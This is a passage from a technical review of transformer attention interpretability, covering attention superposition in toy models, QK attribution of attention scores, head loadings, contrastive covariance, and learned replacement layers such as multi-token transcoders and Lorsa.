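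Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single behaviour, which is to help the model repeat earlier content by identifying what the model is about to mention. They aren't fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest. "Relevant content" is too loose to test, since almost any attended token could count as relevant to someone who already knows what the model wrote next. If the guess is right, replacing heads with better units may not make this behaviour simple, because it could need many dimensions however one divides the layer.

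Another of their heads has a precise description that is too narrow. The team generated 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, but one city was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. On ordinary text, though, some of the head's strongest examples don't involve places, and others involve places from a single region with no odd one out. The team concludes that the description covers only part of what the head does. A high score on sentences written to test a description is weak evidence of how much of a head's behaviour it covers.

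### Toy models of attention superposition

Researchers have mostly studied attention superposition in toy models small enough to analyze in detail. The first of these models build on the mistake described earlier, where a head that stores "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also promotes "keep … in bay".

In May 2023, Anthropic trained small one-layer models on skip-trigrams that conflict in this way. When there were more conflicting skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread each skip-trigram over at least two heads. The team interpreted this as superposition and warned that studying one head in isolation could be misleading.

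Two months later, Anthropic reported that two heads are enough for a large number of conflicting skip-trigrams, with no error at all. Applied to the phrases with "keep", the method works like this:

| Text so far | Head 1 | Head 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "keep … in" | attends to "in", adds 4 to "mind" | attends to "keep", adds nothing | "mind" +4 |
| "keep … at" | attends to "at", adds 4 to "bay" | attends to "keep", adds nothing | "bay" +4 |
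| "… in", without "keep" | attends to "in", adds 4 to "mind" | attends to "in", subtracts 4 from "mind" | 0 |

Head 1 always produces the output that would be right if "keep" had occurred. Head 2 attends to "keep" if it is present, and otherwise cancels Head 1's output. Together they compute a conditional, and adding more phrases that begin with "keep" doesn't require more heads as long as their OV circuits have enough dimensions.

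The trained models were less tidy, with each head handling a subset of the skip-trigrams. Even so, the team wrote that they "no longer feel certain" that superposition was the best description. They had first used that word before they understood the algorithm, when they were comparing the number of heads with the number of skip-trigrams. But the layer's softmax can also compute "if this token is present, otherwise that one", so skip-trigrams are not its natural units. If the conditional is the unit, two heads share one job and nothing has to be compressed.

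Greenspan and Wynroe (2023), in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, looked for superposition in a task where the reading token never changes. Each text contains two numbers from 1 to 4, which may be the same, along with irrelevant numbers and a final 0. The model has to produce an arbitrary token assigned to that pair, regardless of order, so there are ten possible answers. Their main example model had two five-dimensional heads and solved the task perfectly.

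Each head attends to only one of the two numbers, according to a fixed order of preference, and the two orders are reversed. For a text with 3 and 4:

| | Order of preference | Attends to | Can rule out | Raises the answers for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 3 | 2 | {3, 3}, {3, 4}, {1, 3} |
| Head 2 | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 4 | 1 | {4, 4}, {3, 4}, {2, 4} |

Head 1's output can rule out a 2 because the head would have attended to a 2 if there had been one. Only the pair {3, 4} gets support from both heads. A head's output can therefore depend on tokens it does not attend to.

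Greenspan and Wynroe acknowledge that a single head with at least four dimensions can also solve the task. The head can attend equally to both numbers, with each number adding 3 to the pair that contains it twice and 2 to every other pair that contains it. For 3 and 4, the average scores are 2 for {3, 4}, 1.5 for {3, 3} and {4, 4}, and 1 for any other pair that includes a 3 or a 4. The correct pair scores highest, as it does when the two numbers are the same. The two-head model therefore had enough heads, so its solution is a division of labour rather than superposition. Their model with only one dimension per head, which still solved the task perfectly, is a better candidate for superposition. But Greenspan and Wynroe found its attention patterns much harder to interpret, so nobody knows whether it uses superposition.

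In January 2024 Anthropic tried another approach, which was to choose the true attentional features in advance and make a model compress them. The team generated five features, each with an attention pattern A_k and an OV matrix W_k. The model learned how to mix the five into two heads, using the same mixing weights for the patterns and the OV matrices. Let m_k be the pair of numbers that says how strongly feature k enters each head. The two heads together then compute

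Σ_k Σ_l (m_k · m_l) A_k ⊗ W_l

The terms with k = l are the original features. In the other terms, one feature's attention pattern moves another feature's content. These unwanted terms would vanish if the vectors m_k were all at right angles to each other, but five vectors in a plane can't be. If they are evenly spaced and have length 1, neighbours have a dot product of 0.31.

The learned vectors formed a geometric arrangement much like those that neurons form in *Toy Models of Superposition*, mainly when the OV matrices were sparse (most entries were zero). This fits the formula, because an unwanted term does no harm if the attended position contains nothing for W_l to read.

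This model avoids the objection about division of labour because it has more features than heads. But the team chose that shortage of heads, so the experiment shows what attention superposition could look like, not that trained models use it. The team also supplied the attention patterns and let the model give them negative weights, whereas a real head has to compute its pattern with a softmax. Luger and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, say it isn't clear that any of these toy models captures something that happens in real heads.

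Another experiment, described in *Gated Attention Blocks*, tried to undo the sharing in a one-layer model with four heads and five conflicting skip-trigrams. For each of four skip-trigrams, one head could produce the right answer on its own, but the fifth depended on all four heads. The researchers trained a replacement layer of eight heads to match the original's output, with a penalty when several heads moved information between the same two positions. In the replacement layer, each skip-trigram had its own head. The researchers did not work out how the original model combined its heads, so this example is open to the same doubt as Anthropic's first one.

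### Evidence from an 18-layer model

In *Progress on Attention* (April 2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues replaced an attention layer in a trained 18-layer transformer with 100,000 learned units called multi-token transcoder features. Each unit moves one piece of information using its own mixture of the layer's attention patterns. For comparison, they also trained a version in which each unit could use only one head. If every attentional feature had a head to itself, this restriction should do little harm to performance.

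At the same error, units tied to one head usually needed two to four times as many features active at once as units without that restriction. They were also harder to interpret, because they attended far more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. The team called this a "moderate update" towards attention superposition, and asked readers to treat their report like preliminary results from a lab meeting.

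The ratio alone is weaker evidence of superposition than it seems, because heads that duplicate each other would also produce it. If three heads all attend to the previous token and move the same information, one unit that can mix patterns covers all three, but it takes three units if each is tied to a single head. Some duplication is likely, since the units for induction drew mainly on the known induction heads, and several units often had nearly identical mixtures. Duplication does not explain the loss of interpretability as well, because heads that repeat each other should each be easy to interpret. The loss suggests that a combination of heads can isolate a behaviour that the individual heads mix with others.

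Jermyn and colleagues also tested whether attention shares features across layers. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of layer 4, one on those of layer 10, and one on both together, choosing these layers because they had the clearest induction heads. At the same error, the joint dictionary needed roughly half as many active features as the two separate ones combined. The researchers considered this significant evidence that attention represents features across layers.

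That is reasonable as a claim about representations, but it doesn't show that heads in different layers share a computation. A feature written to the residual stream can stay there for many layers. If it is present at both layer 4 and layer 10, the value vectors at both layers are likely to contain it. Two separate dictionaries then count it twice and a joint one counts it once, which would halve the total even if the heads in the two layers shared no computation.

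### Shared heads when the right answer is known

Nobody knows the true list of attentional features in a language model, so it's hard to say whether a head we can't interpret is polysemantic, shares a job with other heads, or has been misunderstood. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) avoids this problem by training transformers on artificial sequences for which the required computation is known exactly.

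*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) studies transformers trained on sequences generated by several independent hidden processes, called factors. For example, each token might report the weather in two unconnected cities. To predict the next token, a model has to keep an estimate for each city and update the two separately. The trained transformers represent the factors in orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream. The paper explains how to check for this separation by measuring how much the subspaces overlap and whether their dimensions add up.

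The study found that some heads specialised in one factor, some worked together on one factor, and some contributed to several, so each factor need not have its own heads. The arrangement depended on how the factors behaved over time, how many heads the model had, and how training went.

The reason is that heads in a layer add their outputs, so the task constrains only the sum. The study introduces a quantity called effective subspace attention, a single number that combines the attention patterns with what the OV circuits route into a factor's subspace. In the simplest case, where head h multiplies the part of the stream belonging to factor f by a number c_hf, a quantity of this kind would be

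e_f(i, j) = Σ_h c_hf A^h_ij

This is the total influence of position j on factor f at position i. Many different sets of heads can give the same total.

For example, suppose the influence of a past token on factor 1 shrinks by a factor of 0.7 with each step back, and its influence on factor 2 shrinks equally fast but also changes sign each time. A single head can't serve factor 2, because attention weights are never negative and the head applies the same OV circuit at every distance. Two heads can serve both factors if one attends to positions an even number of steps back and the other to positions an odd number back:

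| Steps back | Even head | Odd head | Factor 1: even + odd | Factor 2: even − odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 | −0.34 |

The table leaves out the softmax's rescaling, which the OV circuits can undo for a text of fixed length. Neither head is dedicated to one factor, so removing either head would damage both factors. A single attention map would show a head skipping every other token for no obvious reason, but the two heads combined are exactly right for each factor.

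This example is a reason not to interpret heads one at a time, but it isn't superposition. It has two heads and two factors, so each factor could have its own head. Heads can therefore share work and be impossible to interpret individually even when a model has no more attentional features than heads.

### Looking for an example in a real model

In May 2026 Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspected some attentional features were spread over several heads, but had no confirmed example in a real language model. This doesn't contradict the results from the 18-layer model, which concern averages over many thousands of units. Luger and colleagues want an example of one specific behaviour that makes no sense in any individual head but becomes clear when a few heads are studied together. The heads that handle line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku aren't such an example because each can be understood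 separately, even though they cooperate on a complicated computation.

The tools may be part of the reason nobody has found one. Luger and colleagues say they have so far studied one pair of tokens at a time, which hides any logic that depends on tokens competing for attention. Two of the toy models depend on such competition. They also suggest that a feature could be hidden in the weak activations of many heads, each of which looks easy to interpret when it is strongly active.

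Work published since then gives more reasons to expect sharing. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split a model's weights into components that can span several heads. Most components of the query and key matrices had some weight in every head, and none was confined to one. They call this weak evidence that the heads compute jointly, since a component can have weight in a head without that part doing anything important. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) shows theoretically that a layer may need many heads to support a set of tasks, even when a single head could support any one of them.

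Other results suggest that heads are fairly specialised. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the circuits that models use for different tasks. The components shared by two tasks were overwhelmingly MLP blocks, while the attention heads in the circuits were mostly specific to one task. However, an MLP block is much larger than a head, so it is more likely to be useful for any two tasks. A head that appears in only one task's circuit may also do several other things that the chosen tasks don't test.

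If training constrains only the sum of the heads' outputs, models trained from different random starting points should divide the work among their heads differently but have more similar residual streams. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, also from ICML 2026, reports that heads varied between training runs, most of all in the middle layers, while the residual stream was comparatively stable. The division of work isn't entirely arbitrary, though, because training with weight decay, which penalises large weights, made the heads considerably more alike across runs.

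## Explaining attention scores by the features that match

A description of how one or more heads carry out a behaviour has to explain why they attend to one token rather than the others. ACC++ traces an attention score back to the earlier components that raised it, but a person or a language model then has to work out what information those components supplied. Researchers who already have a dictionary of features can describe that information directly by rewriting the score as a list of matches between features at the reading position and features at the attended position.

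### QK attribution

Kamath and colleagues call this method QK attribution. It works because the score, before the softmax, is linear in the residual stream at each of the two positions. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has rewritten both vectors:

x_i = Σ_m a_m v_m + b + e_i (reading position)

x_j = Σ_n c_n v_n + b + e_j (attended position)

Here v_m is the direction of feature m, a_m and c_n are the features' strengths at the two positions, b is a constant bias, and e_i and e_j are the parts that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Substituting both lines into x_iᵀ W_QK x_j and multiplying out gives

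score(i, j) = Σ_m Σ_n a_m c_n (v_mᵀ W_QK v_n) + the terms that contain b or e

The terms add up exactly to the score. The bracket depends only on the weights and measures how well two features match in this head, while the feature strengths depend on the text. With 50 active features on each side, plus the bias and the error, there are 52² = 2,704 terms. Researchers sort them by size and read the largest.

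As an example, take a head that reads from the last word of "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Ignore the bias and the error, and suppose that two features are active at each position. With invented numbers, the contributions to the score of "Sally" might be:

| At the last "Aunt" | "name of an aunt or uncle" on "Sally", strength 3 | "first name" on "Sally", strength 1 |
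|---|---|---|
| "Aunt", strength 2 | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.8 |
| "sadness", strength 1 | 1 × 3 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 1 × (−0.2) = −0.2 |

The score is 3.6, and most of it comes from one pair. According to the table, deleting "name of an aunt or uncle" from the key should lower the score to 0.6, which an experiment can check.

Normalisation and rotary encoding complicate this. When a model normalises the stream before computing queries and keys, researchers replace the normalisation with a linear approximation that holds for the text at hand. With rotary encoding, the match between two features also depends on the distance between their positions, which the list of features does not include. Kamath and colleagues expect position to matter for induction, since a name that follows several titles should attend to the nearest one, but they left the role of position for later work.

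### Finding the heads that carry an edge

A list of matches is useful only for heads that affect the prediction. To find these heads, Kamath and colleagues start from an attribution graph, a diagram for one text in which the nodes are features and each edge measures how much one feature contributed to a later one. Earlier attribution graphs used frozen attention patterns and summed the contributions of all heads. For the sentence about Aunt Sally, such a graph had a strong edge from "Sally" features to the output "Sally". This edge shows that the model answered "Sally" because it attended to "Sally", but not why it attended there.

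The new graphs divide each edge among the heads. Let s be the source feature and t the target feature, with strengths a_s and a_t, at positions p_s and p_t. The share of head h, called its head loading, is

loading_h = a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W^h_OV v_s) · A^h(p_t, p_s)

The bracket measures how far the head's OV circuit turns the source direction into the target direction. The last factor is the attention weight from the target's position to the source's position. A head needs both for a high loading. If a_s = 2 and a_t = 1, a head with a bracket of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.8 has a loading of 0.8, while a head with a bracket of 1.5 and an attention weight of only 0.1 has a loading of 0.3. Once the loadings have identified a few heads, QK attribution explains where those heads attended.

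The formula assumes that the edge passes through only one head. To rule out chains of heads, Kamath and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between neighbouring layers. An edge then has three parts: one through the attention heads of a single layer, one through the MLP, and one that stays in the residual stream. Several heads can still contribute to the same edge, but only in parallel within that layer.

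With these feature checkpoints, one feature's effect on another has to pass through the real MLPs, so the attribution is only a local approximation and may not hold for a slightly different text. In a graph built on transcoders, which replace the MLPs, that effect is linear once the attention patterns are frozen. The team also tried two options that keep the transcoders: placing features on the output of each attention layer, and replacing the layer with learned units. In both cases, reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until unexplained error dominated the graphs.

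### Testing the matches in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The team tried the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wanted to test whether the heads that carry "Sally" to the end of the sentence rely on a match with names of aunts and uncles. They took the heads with large loadings between the two tokens, roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, and weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only inside these heads' QK circuits. This left the content the heads could move unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

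The team suspects that so many heads were needed for one match because of self-repair, in which later heads attend to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. When they froze the attention patterns of all the others, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads.

Explaining an attention score by a single match is also a simplification. When the model has seen "Aunt Mary Sue" and completes a later "Aunt Mary" with "Sue", the heads compare at least two things at once. "Mary" in the query matches "token after 'Mary'" in the key, and separately, "name of an aunt or uncle" matches itself. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", are weak. A rank-one QK circuit could not produce this pattern. If both wanted matches contributed 3, the two cross terms would have to multiply to 9, so they could not both be weak. The head that stored "keep … in mind" and "keep …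 at bay" could not avoid "keep … in bay" for the same reason.

For the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "*, the model predicts "grand". Earlier graphs showed features for "small" feeding features for "large", and the team had guessed that special heads reverse the meaning. *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, a post based on OV matrices, had described heads that map "hot" to "cold" and "north" to "south". Head loadings confirmed that a limited set of heads carries the edge from "small" to "large". QK attribution then pointed to features for "opposite" at the reading position. When the team suppressed these features in the query, the model's preference for "large" fell and its predictions shifted toward "petit" and near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features in the key had a similar but smaller effect.

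The multiple-choice prompt asks when World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The heads that fetch "B" match "correct answer" features on the key side with query-side features indicating that the model has to answer a multiple-choice question. They also match them with the constant bias on the query side, which gives these heads some tendency to attend to correct answers at any time. The team weakened the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B, either alone or while adding them to option A or C, and reported that the resulting answers supported this mechanism. In November 2025, Anthropic followed up with 129 two-option questions and found that other feature pairs can lower the correct answer's attention score enough for such heads to select the wrong option.

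This explains the choice of option B only if something has already marked 1945 as correct. The graph suggests that the mark comes from combining features for 1945 with features for the end of the war, but error terms hid the inputs that came from other tokens, so the trace stopped there.

The most surprising result concerns a simpler question. Asked to say yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", the model answers "Yes", and with "red" it answers "No". One would expect the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the one given, but the team found no clear evidence of this. Instead, the attention from the colour word to "banana" depends on whether the two fit:

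| Colour in the question | Heads that attend to "banana" | Feature they help to produce |
|---|---|---|
| yellow | concordance heads | "plausible properties of things" |
| red | discordance heads | "discordant statements" |

The heads read much the same features from "banana" in both cases, so a graph with frozen patterns could not explain the difference, which came from the attention scores. The pair banana–yellow raises the score in the concordance heads and lowers it in the discordance heads, and banana–red does the reverse. The team added a "red" feature to these heads' queries and weakened a "yellow" one, which shifted the heads' attention and switched the answer from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of one such head could also switch the answer.

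The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". In the concordance heads, a feature for numbers five apart matched "5" positively and "6" negatively. The weights, which can be examined without a feature dictionary, also fit this account. The eigenvalues of W_QK are mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads. This is good evidence that the two groups do different jobs, but it does not establish how wide a range of statements they can check, and the team calls its conclusion preliminary.

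### Two heads that tokens alone do not explain

QK attribution also helps explain heads whose attention patterns look odd. In a poem that Luger and colleagues examined, a head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not occurred before, so this cannot be ordinary induction. The largest match is between a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound, so the head is doing induction on rhymes.

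Only the matching is fuzzy, since the OV circuit still takes the feature "this token is a line break" and writes "say a line break", just as it does in a literal induction head. In Olah's notation, the query contains X and the key contains prev(X), where X is now a sound instead of a token. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, match "aunt" with "uncle", or match the first item of one list with the first item of another. Literal induction tends to occur in early layers and the fuzzier kinds in the middle of the model. The usual way of finding induction heads measures their attention after an exact repetition of a token, so it underestimates the fuzzier ones.

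The second head is the one that attends from a country's name to the one foreign city in a list. Its queries and keys explain how. The team computed a query for each country and a key for each city, subtracted the average of each kind, and compared their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones:

| Comparison | Mean cosine similarity |
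|---|---|
| A country and its own cities, in the residual stream | +0.17 |
| A country's query and the keys of its own cities | −0.47 |
| A country's query and the keys of cities elsewhere | +0.01 |

The query and key matrices reverse the sign of a relation that is positive in the residual stream. The head therefore lowers the scores of the other cities and has no particular match for the foreign one, a mechanism the team calls same-set suppression. The softmax then gives the foreign city the attention that remains. If four cities score −2 and the foreign one scores 0, the foreign one gets 65% of the attention that goes to the cities.

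On ordinary text the pattern is harder to recognise. In one passage, the head attended from "Ivory", the first part of "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" with a weight of 0.87. QK attribution suggested a reason, since the top pair matched an Ivory Coast feature in the query with a Zambia feature on "a". The passage was about a trip to Zambia and had earlier mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit. The team looked for a head that attends from "a" to "chikumbuso" and found one that writes the same Zambia features the later head reads. This is K-composition, which is not visible from the tokens alone.

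Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight on "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, and replacing it with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, reduced the weight to 0.10. Suppression within a set predicts both reductions. Replacing it with each of the other 51 African countries gave a median weight of 0.27, higher than with Zambia but still far below 0.87. So the contrast between countries accounts for part of the original weight, and something more specific to Ivory Coast or to its match with Zambia probably accounts for the rest.

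### Contrastive covariance

All these results depend on a feature dictionary, which is expensive to train and always leaves an error term. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, do without one. A researcher first names a property that might matter, such as the category of a word, and collects pairs of queries and keys in which the property matches and pairs in which it does not, with everything else the same on average. The method then compares the average products of queries and keys:

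ΔC = E[q kᵀ | match] − E[q kᵀ | mismatch]

E is an average over many examples. Each product q kᵀ is a square matrix whose width is the head dimension. Anything unrelated to the property should cancel in the difference.

Suppose that queries and keys have two entries, one for colour and one for size, each equal to 1 or −1. The query is (c, s), a matching key is (c, u) and a mismatching key is (−c, u), where c, s and u are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1. Averaged over many examples, the products are

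match: [ 1 0 ; 0 0 ]  mismatch: [ −1 0 ; 0 0 ]

and ΔC = [ 2 0 ; 0 0 ]. Its rank is one, so the head uses one dimension to compare colours, and its singular vectors pick out the first entry of the query and of the key. In a real head, the singular value decomposition of ΔC gives a basis for the property on each side. Lee and colleagues take as the rank the number of directions needed to account for 99% of the sum of squared entries.

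They tested the method on single attention heads that they trained to find one of 16 items by matching two hidden properties, so the right answer was known in advance. The method recovered the number of dimensions of each property as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. To test the subspaces that the method found for the two properties, they swapped the parts of the keys in those subspaces between the correct item and another one. Swapping the parts for both properties moved all the attention to the other item, while swapping random subspaces of the same size moved much less. When the two properties together needed more dimensions than the head had, the head represented them in overlapping directions, and the recovered numbers were wrong. It is unknown how often this happens in language models.

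The next experiments used Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. Some heads in these models act as filters. Given a list of things and a category such as fruit, they attend to the fruit. In the Llama model, each of five categories took up a single dimension, and swapping the five-dimensional subspace between two items moved much, but not all, of the attention from one to the other. Other heads answer questions such as "The apple is in Box O. The banana is in Box Z. Which box is the banana in?" They can find the box by the order of the pairs (the banana came second) or by the word "banana" itself. Order usually took up two or three dimensions, and word identity nine or ten. Swapping either subspace moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

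The same subspaces divide up a score. One splits the query into a part for order, a part for word identity and a remainder, and takes the dot product of each part with the key:

score = score from order + score from identity + remainder

In the team's worked example, identity contributes more to the score than order does, possibly just because it has more dimensions. Part of the score remains unexplained. The split also shows that the order part favours one wrong box and the identity part favours another, near misses that are barely visible in the final attention weights. If the two subspaces overlap, the result depends on which one is removed first.

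The main limitation of ΔC is that it can only find a property that someone thought to look for. It would have been a good way to confirm the match between rhymes, but it would not have suggested looking for rhymes. The properties people name may also differ from the units the head uses. In the toy models with continuous properties, for example, the heads split each property into several independent matches.

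### QK diagonalisation

Jermyn and colleagues proposed in 2025 to learn the matches from the model's own attention patterns. One encoder turns a head's queries into features and a second encoder does the same for its keys, and each query feature may interact with only one key feature:

score(i, j) ≈ Σ_n f_n(q_i) g_n(k_j)

They called this QK diagonalisation, because only the diagonal of the table of pairs remains. With 50 active features on each side, QK attribution would produce 2,500 pairs and QK diagonalisation at most 50. The training compares the resulting attention pattern with the original, which makes sense because differences between very low scores disappear in the softmax and don't need explaining.

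In early experiments with one dimension per feature, the team struggled to match the original patterns closely while using far fewer features at a time than the head has dimensions. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the match, and adding more did not help. Many of these were interesting, such as features for induction on surnames or on syllables that start with C or K. The team suspected that one-dimensional features are not enough and moved on to features with more dimensions, but no later result under this name seems to have appeared. In 2026 Luger and colleagues still suspected that rank-one pieces cannot reproduce every real head, and could not say how large the pieces would have to be.

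### From scores to attention weights

QK attribution explains a token's attention score, but not how the softmax turns that score into a weight, which also depends on the other tokens' scores. In the invented example, "Sally" scored 3.6. Its weight is 0.95 if the only other token scores 0.6, but 0.27 if that token scores 4.6, even though the table of matches for "Sally" is the same in both cases.

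Take the head that suppresses a country's own cities. Someone who lists the matches for the foreign city may find nothing large, because the head attends to that city as a result of the other cities' negative scores. Kamath and colleagues can compute the matches at every position, including negative ones, but have no automatic way to pick out those that determined where the head attends, so a researcher has to look through them.

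One partial answer is to explain the difference between two scores:

score(i, j) − score(i, l) = x_iᵀ W_QK (x_j − x_l)

This score difference splits into feature pairs just as a single score does, and any match that raises both positions' scores equally cancels out. However, it requires choosing a rival position l, and a long text has thousands of candidates. ACC++ avoids this choice by using the softmax to rank its signals, but those signals are directions in the QK circuit that still need a description.

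*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that competition also gives queries and keys different roles. A query feature has a fixed amount of attention to distribute, so it only has to match one key feature much better than the others. A key feature attracts a lot of attention overall only if it beats other key features for many different queries. The analysis lets all the features in the dictionary compete with each other, which makes it possible to study a head from its weights alone. In an actual text, the competitors are positions that each carry many features at once, so a feature that wins against the whole dictionary can still lose to the combination of features at another position.

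## Replacing an attention layer with simpler learned units

QK attribution and earlier methods keep the trained heads as their units and try to explain what each one does. If some jobs are spread across several heads and some heads do several jobs, a head-by-head description may never be simple, however good the explanations are. Researchers have therefore trained new units that together reproduce a layer's output, in the hope that each unit will have only one job. SAEs do this for activations, and transcoders do it for MLPs. An attention layer is harder to replace because each unit has to determine both what information to move and which positions to move it from.

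The attempts differ mainly in how much they keep of the original layer:

| Method | One unit | Source of the attention patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output SAE | a direction in the layer's output | the original heads |
| Attention replacement layer | a whole new head | learned from scratch |
| Multi-token transcoder | one direction to read, one to write, and a mixture of heads | mixtures of the original patterns |
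| Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) | a head that moves a single number | learned, and shared within groups of units |
| Parameter decomposition | a rank-one piece of a weight matrix | the pieces of the original weights |

### A dictionary for the layer's output

The simplest method leaves the heads alone and trains an ordinary SAE on the sum of their outputs. Because that sum is linear once the attention patterns are known, the input to each feature splits exactly by head and by position:

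input to the feature at i = Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (w · W^h_OV x_j) + constant

Here w is the SAE's encoder direction for this feature. If a feature has a strength of 5, one head attending to "fox" might contribute 3 and another head attending to the same word might contribute 2. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane et al., 2024) used this method and found features to which several heads contributed. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang et al., 2025) counts this as evidence of attention superposition, although duplicate heads could again explain it.

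Jermyn and colleagues also trained such SAEs. The features were broadly interpretable, and some of them handled induction or succession (continuing a sequence such as Monday, Tuesday). But the heads that contribute to a feature vary from text to text, and the dictionary shows where a feature arrives but not where it comes from. Adding these features to attribution graphs let the team locate a step of attention in a particular layer and position. This helped less than they had expected, because the new features often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from them.

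### Training a wider attention layer

Jermyn and colleagues had first tried a more ambitious method, training a new attention layer with many more heads to reproduce the original layer's outputs from the same inputs. The new layer did not reuse the original's weights or attention patterns, so success would have explained both where the original layer attends and what information it moves.

More heads alone do not make a layer readable, so the team added a penalty on complicated heads. For each head it is

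(nuc(W_QK) · nuc(W_OV))^β, with β between 1/2 and 1

The nuclear norm of a matrix W, written nuc(W), is the sum of its singular values, which are the factors by which W stretches its independent directions. It grows with both the number of directions and how much W stretches them.

An example with β = 0.75 and every direction given a strength of 1 shows why β has to lie in that range. Suppose one head performs two independent skip-trigrams, each of which needs one direction in the QK circuit and one in the OV circuit. The penalty for this head is (2 × 2)^0.75 = 2.83, while two heads with one skip-trigram each have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, so separating them is better. An induction head that matches along three directions and copies along three, where any match can go with any content, has a penalty of (3 × 3)^0.75 = 5.20. If its OV circuit were divided among three heads, each would have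 to keep the full three-dimensional match, and the total penalty would rise to 3 × 3^0.75 = 6.84, so keeping the head whole is better. The skip-trigrams would stay in one head if β were below 1/2, and the induction head would be split if β were above 1.

Some heads in the replacement layer performed a specific skip-trigram, and others appeared to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. The layer was hard to scale to many heads and had many settings to choose, and the team had no clear measure for comparing the results. They attributed these problems more to the training than to the idea, and concluded that the approach could probably work but would not be easy.

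### Borrowing the original attention patterns

The multi-token transcoder avoids some of these difficulties by giving up on explaining the patterns. It has three parts. An encoder, much like an SAE's, computes the strength f_n of each feature n at every position. A head-loading vector ℓ_n then mixes the original heads' attention patterns into one pattern for that feature, and the mixed pattern carries the strengths to other positions. Finally, a decoder writes the result along the feature's output direction d_n:

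output(i) = Σ_n d_n Σ_j P^n_ij f_n(x_j), where P^n = Σ_h ℓ_nh A^h + ℓ_n0 Id

The identity term lets a feature stay where it is. Training minimises the squared error together with a penalty that keeps most features off.

Mixtures can contain negative amounts, unlike a single head's attention weights. Many of the 100,000 features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. Jermyn and colleagues were unsure why, but suggested that these features might detect edges. For example, if a feature for being inside a quotation has strengths 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 0 at six positions, subtracting each strength from the next gives 0, 2, 0, 0, −2, where the 2 marks the start of the quotation and the −2 marks its end.

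One of the more surprising features attended to items that break a pattern, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s or the first irregular line in repetitive code. Another tracked negative sentiment that the text was about to reverse, and its output changed sign at the reversal. When the team trained the transcoder to predict the whole residual stream after the layer, which includes the MLP's output, many features attended only to the present token and so acted like MLP features. Some features still did this when the target was the attention output alone, though fewer, so heads also do a little processing within a position.

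The architecture is based on the assumption that what an attention layer moves is coupled to where it moves it. To test this, Jermyn and colleagues took features from an SAE, which is trained without any information about attention, and moved each one through the head that carried it most strongly in the given text. The multi-token transcoder's features looked somewhat cleaner. In a second comparison, they froze the SAE's features and trained only the single head and the output direction for each. This did slightly better than the multi-token transcoder when very few features were active and about as well or much worse otherwise, and its features were fuzzier. The team concluded that what is moved and where it is moved are probably coupled. The second comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, though, because an SAE has to use some of its features for information that attention never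 moves, and that alone could explain its worse results.

### Low-rank sparse attention

In low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), He et al. let the units learn their own attention patterns. Each unit is a head whose value at each position is a single number. It reads one direction at each earlier position, averages the resulting numbers using its attention weights, and writes the average along one output direction. At each position, the layer keeps only the units with the largest averages.

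| | Heads in an original layer | Lorsa units | Separate QK circuits | Units kept per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 6,144 | 96 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 32,768 | 256 | 128 |

In Pythia-160M, the units' QK circuits have 64 dimensions, the same as those of the original heads. To save parameters, groups of 64 units share a QK circuit. Each group is close to an ordinary head whose 64 value dimensions can switch on and off separately. Even with this sharing, the new layer has eight times as many parameters as the old one.

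To test how much the learned attention patterns matter, He and colleagues trained the layer in three ways. It left 11.3% of the variance in the original output unexplained when the QK weights started out random, 11.2% when they started from the original weights, and 12.4% when they were fixed at the original weights. They infer that the learned circuits contain information missing from the original ones. The gain is small, which suggests that most of Lorsa's accuracy comes from dividing up what the heads move, and only a little from attending differently.

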